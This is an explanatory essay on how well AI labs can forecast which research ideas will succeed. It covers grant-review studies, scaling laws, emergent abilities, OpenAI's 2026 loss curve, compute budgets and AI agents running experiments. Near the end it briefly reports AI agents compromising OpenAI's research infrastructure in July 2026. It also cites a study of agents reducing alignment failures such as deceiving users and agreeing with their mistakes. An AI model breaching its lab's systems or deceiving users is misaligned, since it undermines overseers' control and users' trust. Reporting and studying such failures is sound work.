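AI models appear to be weaker at picking the better idea. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those in the scientist's published work, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. AI agents can also do very well once they have a fixed problem and can run experiments on it. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the best model used compute more efficiently than the best human experts.

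Whether a question was worth asking is hard to measure. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used how quickly a paper gathers citations, reasoning that influential work gets cited fast. Frontier models predicted this badly, but a paper can also gather citations because its topic is fashionable.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the work but did far worse on the concrete approaches. Matching the field is an odd target for a lab looking for breakthroughs, because a model would score low for an excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of.

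### Grant reviewers and the top of the list

The largest test of whether experts can predict research success comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has panels of scientists score grant applications, and funds those with the best scores. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined the outcomes of more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. The link held after accounting for applicants' earlier publications and institutions, so the reviewers were not just rewarding reputation.

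*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) uses the same data but finds that, among grants scoring in the best 20%, the score was a poor guide to which projects would be productive. It covers only these grants because the NIH was by then rejecting most applications, so the real decisions were among the strongest.

Both findings can be true. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.43 with results across all applications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and results both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the correlation falls to about 0.22 among the top-scoring fifth of applications. Reviewers who could pick the better of two random applications 64% of the time would be right only about 57% of the time within that group. The same reviewers do worse there because the applications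 have more similar scores, which makes the scores less useful for predicting results.

The same is probably true inside a lab, where managers may be quite good at rejecting weak proposals but close to guessing when they choose among the ten strongest. The same pattern would also help explain why the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did so badly, since all the ideas came from papers that conferences had already accepted.

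Citations are an imperfect measure of success, and the scores may partly cause the results they seem to predict, for example if projects with higher scores get more money. No one knows what the rejected projects would have achieved, so the data can't show whether a panel turned down one that would have changed medicine.

### Forecasting the whole field

It might be easier to predict the progress of AI as a whole, as Pachocki does, than the success of a single project.

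Forecasters have found it difficult even to predict when AI will reach a given milestone. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly experts on AI and other risks to humanity. One question was when an AI system would reach the standard of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI experts had given 8.6%.

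The Institute reviewed the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters and the experts had both expected slower progress on AI benchmarks. Across four benchmark questions, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

Four questions are too few to show that forecasts about AI are generally bad, especially since anyone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. The errors do suggest that knowing the direction of progress, as Pachocki claims to, is itself an achievement. They provide almost no evidence about whether anyone could have picked the projects responsible.

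### What 64% accuracy is worth to a lab

Suppose a lab has 300 possible projects, about as many as OpenAI has ranked against one another, and a forecaster who can pick the better of two projects 64% of the time. To work out how much the forecaster helps, assume that the projects' true quality and the forecaster's predictions are both normally distributed, with correlation r.

Take two projects at random. The forecaster orders them correctly if the project with the higher prediction also has the higher quality, so that the difference in predictions and the difference in quality have the same sign. These two differences also have a correlation of r, and for normal distributions the chance that they have the same sign is:

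1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Setting this equal to 0.64 gives arcsin(r) = 0.14π, or about 0.44, and so r is about 0.43.

The highest of 300 values drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. This applies to both the true quality of the best project and the predicted quality of the forecaster's favourite. Because the predictions are only partly right, the favourite's true quality is on average r × 2.9, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy.

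| Pairs ordered correctly | Correlation r | Average true quality of the favourite among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.9 |

An average gain of 1.2 standard deviations is well worth having, because a project at that level is better than almost 90% of the others and the forecast costs very little compared with running 300 projects. But the forecaster's top choice will be the best of the 300 only about 5% of the time, which is about 15 times as often as a random pick would be.

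The lab can do much better if it uses the forecasts to make a shortlist. The best project will be among the 30 with the highest predictions a little less than half the time, and among the top 60 about two-thirds of the time. At this level of accuracy, the forecasts are more useful for ruling out projects than for picking a single one.

How much the lab loses by missing the best project depends on how steeply value rises with quality. If each standard deviation of quality triples a project's value, a project 2.9 standard deviations above average is worth about 24 times as much as an average one, while a project 1.2 above is worth only about four times as much. If the distribution of value has a heavy tail, as in the data on patents and start-ups, the project that the forecaster failed to rank first can easily hold most of the value.

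Even these figures may overstate how well forecasters can predict breakthroughs. The tests judged every pair of ideas on existing benchmarks, but a breakthrough may produce an ability that no benchmark measures yet. The trained models learned from thousands of earlier results, which helps when a new idea resembles old ones. Their accuracy fell when Mule and colleagues tested them in unfamiliar fields, and an idea that changes the whole field is likely to be even less familiar. Breakthroughs are also so rare that a set of 45 or even 1,585 pairs may contain none, so a forecaster could score 77% on such a set without being able to recognise a breakthrough.

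However, the forecasters in these tests mostly had to judge ideas from written descriptions. A lab can also run a small experiment before deciding whether to use a lot of compute on an idea, and it may learn more from the result than from an expert's opinion of the proposal.

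## What small experiments predict about large training runs

The best evidence that a lab can predict results comes from small training runs. After choosing a method, a lab can train some small models with it, plot their losses, and often predict quite precisely the loss of a model that will cost thousands of times more to train. It is much harder to predict what the large model will be able to do, or whether another method would have been better at full size.

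### How a scaling law works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to compute a model's loss. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 1.39 if the probability is 25% and 0.69 if it is 50%. The loss is the average of these values over every token in the test text. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

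No model reaches a loss of zero on ordinary text, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A common scaling law for loss allows for this:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used, a is how far the loss is above E when C = 1, and b determines how quickly the loss falls toward E as C increases.

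To use the formula, a team trains several small models with the same data mix, network design and rules for choosing the training settings. It then finds the values of E, a and b that best fit the measured losses, and puts the large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If E = 1.7, a = 2.0 and b = 0.05, the loss is 3.70 at C = 1, and the first three tenfold increases lower it by 0.22, 0.19 and 0.17.

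Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, made such curves famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Some of the trends they found held as the quantity they varied grew more than ten-million-fold. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of its partial results. Researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict the loss GPT-4 would reach on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

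OpenAI made the forecast before it had the result, so hindsight bias can't explain the success. Selection bias might explain some of it, since a company can decide whether to publish a forecast after seeing how it turned out. Still, a curve that stays accurate over a factor of 10,000 is a much better forecast than anyone has managed by reading research proposals.

The forecast covered only one training recipe, though, and a smooth, accurate curve doesn't show that the recipe is the best use of compute. The 2020 scaling laws, which were based on smooth curves, suggested spending most additional compute on bigger models and relatively little on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Its 70-billion-parameter model, trained on about four times as much data as an earlier 280-billion-parameter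 model, used about the same compute and did better on most tests.

Labs still rely on loss. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows, which needs its own scaling curve.

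In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to look for a way to predict large reinforcement learning runs from smaller ones. They measured the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it sooner. A method could therefore look better early in training and end up worse. With a stable recipe, they fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and predicted the rest well. This prediction reached only twice the compute used to fit the curve, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4.

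### When a small test picks the wrong recipe

A lab usually runs small experiments to choose between recipes, which is harder than forecasting how one recipe will perform. For example, recipes A and B might both have E = 1.7, with a = 2.0 and b = 0.05 for A, and a = 2.2 and b = 0.065 for B. C measures compute in units of one small run, so a small run has C = 1 and the final training run has C = 10,000.

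| Compute | Loss with recipe A | Loss with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.59 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| 575 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.96 | 2.91 |

A lab that compares the recipes at C = 1 will choose A, the wrong recipe for its final run. It would make the same mistake at C = 100 if it looked only at which recipe was ahead. The final difference is only 0.05, but matching B with recipe A would take about 2.4 times as much compute.

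The lab can avoid the mistake if it notices that B is catching up. Suppose it tests both recipes at C = 1 and C = 10 and already knows E. With perfect measurements, it would find that B becomes better at about C = 575. But if it measured B's loss at C = 10 as 0.02 too high, an error of about half a percent, it would expect B to catch up only at about C = 9,200. The two recipes would then look about equally good for the final run. Tests at larger sizes make the estimate more reliable but take more compute.

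In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI tested how reliably experiments on small models show which training data will be better for a larger one. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 different collections of text, then compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for the 1-billion-parameter model.

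This is much better than the 64% that a trained AI forecaster achieved on descriptions of unpublished ideas. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a lab that orders 80% of pairs correctly and picks its favourite of 300 projects would get one about 2.3 standard deviations above average, instead of 1.2. But the comparison somewhat overstates the value of small experiments, because the large models in *DataDecide* were less than seven times the size of the small ones, and frontier models are far larger than either.

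Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. In the example of A and B, by contrast, fitting curves was the only way to get the right answer. The results probably differ because few pairs of collections switched order over the range Magnusson and colleagues tested, while every fitted curve added some error.

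Some improvements depend on scale far more than the choice of data did here. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) began with an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and counting others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

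Most of the missing gain came from improvements that help large models more. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two had different exponents (b in the formula), so the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. With this included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain. They got part of that figure by extending curves beyond their experiments, so the exact number is uncertain. But a lab that had tried the transformer only on tiny models would have seen only a small part of its benefit at scale.

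Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A lab could easily reject such an idea after a small test, since a 10% gain may not seem worth the extra complexity. Davidson notes that some ideas even do harm at small sizes.

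Davidson also describes how a lab could check how much of an efficiency gain depends on scale. Suppose its 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 calculations and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The new methods then look about 3.3 times as efficient. Now suppose the lab trains a model with the new methods but only the 10^25 calculations it used in 2025. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains shows how much depends on scale. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson is guessing at how AI companies measure progress.

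A small test can also overstate a gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress in pretraining since 2019 came from data and how much from the models. They trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public data collections from different years, using up to 10^19 calculations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

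Patel and Han warn against treating their result as a reason to move staff to data work. A small network has little spare capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and messier collection. Many model improvements also keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Small experiments don't show this benefit, because small runs would have worked without them.

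Many small results carry over to large training runs. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. One contribution, a method called Muon for adjusting a network's parameters, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Nobody has published how many other tricks from the contest failed at that size, so the success rate is unknown.

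### From loss to abilities

Predicting the loss is not enough, because loss doesn't determine what a model can do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes an early attempt to predict ability directly. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The forecast was very accurate for one group of problems that the report plots, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a different test, in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

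In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that scores on downstream tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. On other tasks, the scores jumped, moved erratically or got worse as the models improved. Small changes in the set-up could also have large effects. For example, changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. So a lab that finds a predictable trend on one task can't assume it will hold for another task or a new training recipe.

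Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and whose parameters anyone can download. A simple formula using only loss after pretraining and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But he fitted the formula to scores he already had, which is easier than forecasting the scores of new models.

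The release date matters because later models score higher than earlier ones with the same loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall (the margin of error is 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this ratio applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, even a perfect forecast of the next model's loss would not predict a large part of its improvement.

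OpenAI has released models with similar pretraining losses but different capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Someone who extended OpenAI's loss curve in 2023 could have predicted the loss correctly for years without foreseeing reasoning models.

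Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though not on every measure. An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, fitted a single straight line throughout. A lab that used WeirdML to look for breakthroughs might therefore have missed reasoning models, even though they changed the field.

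### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers also disagree about why tasks are harder to predict than loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. For example, on some arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, but the larger versions did much better. If many important abilities are like this, derisking runs will give little warning of them.

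Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
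|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models grow, their test scores can rise steadily when partly correct answers earn credit, but stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its scores improved much more smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

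The scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, including when the tasks were scored with smoother measures. And even if the underlying ability improves gradually, the jump in usefulness is real, because a customer who wants a working program has no use for one that is 80% correct.

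Labs that track the probability a small model gives to the right answer may see progress well before the model gets any answers right. In *DataDecide*, small experiments using measures of this kind picked the better training data for a large model more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the large model's compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a particular task, which made the jump in performance appear at a smaller size. In some cases, they could then predict the jump for models with up to four times as much compute.

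Both approaches need a test for the ability being predicted, which limits their use for breakthroughs. Once people know which ability appeared, they can usually find a measure that shows it improving smoothly. Before that, a lab would have to guess which of many possible abilities to track.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI publicly showed what happens when someone extends an old curve. Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on code that its models had not seen in training. He acknowledged that this would help competitors, but thought it was more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking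 results in mathematics.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and a colleague fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In the nine months after the change, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 at the earlier rate, compared with almost 0.12 at the later one.

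Standard scaling laws suggest that if a lab keeps one recipe and multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the loss will approach E in smaller and smaller steps. To make the loss fall faster, the lab has to increase compute much more quickly or change the recipe.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw argues that ordinary events explain most of the jump at OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with large runs, applied two years of improvements at once, and used computing power it hadn't been able to use before. This is a guess from public information, but it fits the timing well and doesn't require any sudden increase in the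 speed of research.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against compute, because a chart by date doesn't show whether a loss fell because of a better recipe or a bigger run. The early line also averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, and then changed little up to GPT-5.2. The ratio therefore depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

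Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, which was by testing its models on a small amount of code. One of Ord's criticisms is that newer models train on more code, so they would improve on a test of code anyway. Ivanov's results for open models hardly changed when he used web text instead, which makes this worry less serious but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear, as Techkoll reports. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

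More surprisingly, two broad indices of AI capabilities show no matching change in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. A model that gets better at this can improve on benchmarks while its loss stays about the same. OpenAI's progress may have shifted from this kind of improvement to reductions in loss. If so, the loss curve would have been a poor guide to the speed of progress in both periods, because abilities rose for years with little change in the loss and then rose no faster when the loss fell sharply.

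New methods can also reach different labs at different times. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes. If he is right, an Anthropic manager who extended the company's trend in early 2025 would have underestimated its later progress, even though the method that would speed it up was already working at OpenAI.

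This is consistent with the GPT-4 forecast, because OpenAI's researchers already knew the recipe and the amount of compute when they made it, and predicted only the resulting loss. Anyone extending a trend by date must also assume that the lab will keep finding improvements and adding compute at the old pace. OpenAI's staff may have foreseen the 2026 drop once they had small runs with the new recipe. The published chart can't rule this out, because it shows the losses the models reached but no earlier forecasts. Outsiders had no small runs with the new recipe to extend, and neither did OpenAI before it found the improvements in that recipe.

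Forecasts depend heavily on which trend line is used. According to the overfeed.news summary, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new pace and in almost three years at the old one.

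## How long experiments take and what they cost

A lab runs many small experiments, each costing much less than a final training run. These experiments and other preparatory work seem to use several times as much of a lab's computing budget as the runs that produce its released models.

### What the spending records show

The best-known estimate covers OpenAI's spending on training and research compute in 2024. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, and is based on press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion.

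Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between about April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Its final run used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give roughly $390 million. With the other models, the total came to about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion.

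These inputs are rough, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 ranges from $130 million with the lowest values to $1.2 billion with the highest, which is still less than a quarter of the total. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the rest of the year. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on audited accounts, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. That presumably includes salaries, so $5 billion for compute is plausible.

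In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared this estimate with the spending of two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their figures when they went public.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
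| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the number of calculations used to train each released model into dollars. For example, a chip that can do 9.89 × 10^14 calculations a second, running at 25% of its peak speed, needs about 1.1 million hours for 10^24 calculations. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.2 million. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later, since companies pay for the research before a model comes out.

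MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to spend less on exploration, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

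Besides ideas that failed, the 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to basic research, generating training data, models that OpenAI had not released, and probably work on products. Even a lab that knew which ideas would work would need some of this, and successful ideas need experiments too. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost. The records show that labs spend much more than it would take to carry out a known plan, but not how much of the extra spending is due to not knowing which ideas will work.

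Budgets have grown substantially since 2024. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The company used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest to run models for users. If the split is the same in 2026 and final training runs still take 10% of the research half, OpenAI will spend more than $22 billion on experiments and other preparatory work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either share still holds.

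Anthropic had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

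### Why results come slowly

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. One reason is the length of large training runs. GPT-4.5's final run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a round figure for a new run.

Slow tests limit how often a lab can try again. If each test takes three months, a team can run four in a year, one after another. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 34%. With one-week tests, the team could run 52, and that chance would rise to 99.6%. A lab can run several tests at once, but those tests can't build on each other's results.

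Teams may also have to wait for chips. If 20 teams each need a two-week run and the lab has room for four runs at a time, the last four teams start after eight weeks and get their results after ten. Denain and Wu mention waiting between runs but don't say how long the waits are. An episode at OpenAI suggests that demand for free chips is high. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where OpenAI's researchers could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

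Safety problems can also interrupt the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release while it tightened security.

Some gains appear only after a later stage of training. A change to pretraining might be valuable mainly because it helps the model learn more from reinforcement learning. The team can't see that benefit in the pretraining loss, so it has to wait for both stages to finish. Later training can also undo a gain, so an early success may not last until the model's release.

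The tasks are getting longer too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Suppose an agent completes a two-day task half the time, and a new training method would raise that to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need nearly 400 attempts with each method, or more than 1,500 days of agent time in total. A lab could finish in two days by running all the attempts at once, but it would need enough chips for almost 800 copies of the agent.

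Running copies in parallel helps less with training, because each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous round produced. If the model must finish its task before each adjustment, 100 rounds take about 17 hours with ten-minute tasks and 200 days with two-day tasks. Labs can shorten training by rewarding partial progress, but then they need a reliable way to recognise progress before the task is finished.

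### Dropping ideas in rounds

A lab can save a lot of compute by running small tests of many ideas, dropping the worst and running larger tests of the rest. Researchers call this successive halving, though the lab doesn't have to keep half the ideas each time. For example, a lab could start with 64 ideas, keep the best quarter after each round and make the next test four times as large.

| Round | Ideas tested | Units of compute for each | Total for the round |
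|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The whole process takes 256 units. Testing all 64 ideas at full size would take 64 × 64, or 4,096 units, 16 times as much.

The full-size run uses only a quarter of the compute, close to MiniMax's share. The winning idea uses 85 of the 256 units over the four rounds, and the other 171 (67%) go to ideas the lab drops. A lab can therefore use most of its compute on losing ideas even if it chooses its experiments sensibly.

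The early tests don't have to be very accurate for this to help. If the best idea has an 80% chance of surviving each of the three cuts, it reaches the final round 0.8^3, or 51%, of the time. If the lab instead used its 256 units for full-size tests of four ideas chosen at random, it would test the best one only 6% of the time.

But the 80% figure assumes that the best idea has a fair chance in a small test. An idea that helps only at large scale, like the recipe that overtook its rival partway through the earlier scaling example, will probably be eliminated in the first round. Repeating the small test won't help, because the measurement is correct for small models but doesn't apply to large ones.

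The lab can reduce this risk by starting with larger tests, such as 64 ideas at 4 units each, then 16 at 16 units and 4 at 64. The total is 768 units, three times the original total but less than a fifth of what would be needed to test every idea at full size. The lab could also keep a few ideas that did badly in round one if there is good reason to think they will improve with scale. Someone would have to judge those reasons, so the selection would again depend partly on taste.

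Elimination is the cheapest plan but, as with the prototype aircraft, not the fastest. If every run uses the same number of chips, so that larger runs take proportionally longer, the winning idea needs 85 units of time to get through all four rounds. A lab with enough chips to test every idea at full size at once would have its answer after 64 units.

Chen and colleagues suggest studying when to stop an experiment early and which short, cheap measurements predict the results of long, expensive ones. Successive halving depends on good answers to both questions.

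### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents can now do much of the work around an experiment, such as writing the code, monitoring the run and finding bugs. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were already doing about three times as many days of work as the human research staff. That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers, apparently because agents are so good at fixing problems with the research software. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

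It is hard to say how much faster the research has become. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much scientific output. Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

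Faster labour also doesn't shorten the training time. Suppose an experiment takes ten days of design, coding and debugging, followed by ten days of training. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the whole experiment takes 11 days instead of 20. Even faster agents could save at most one more day.

Agents do much better when training is quick. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. Each trial used one chip for about 30 minutes, so the computing probably cost only a few dollars. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result, averaged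 over several benchmarks in a way that rewarded improving all of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

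This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas to begin with, because they could learn from about 150 trials, while the researchers had none to learn from. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the leading methods also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had not seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

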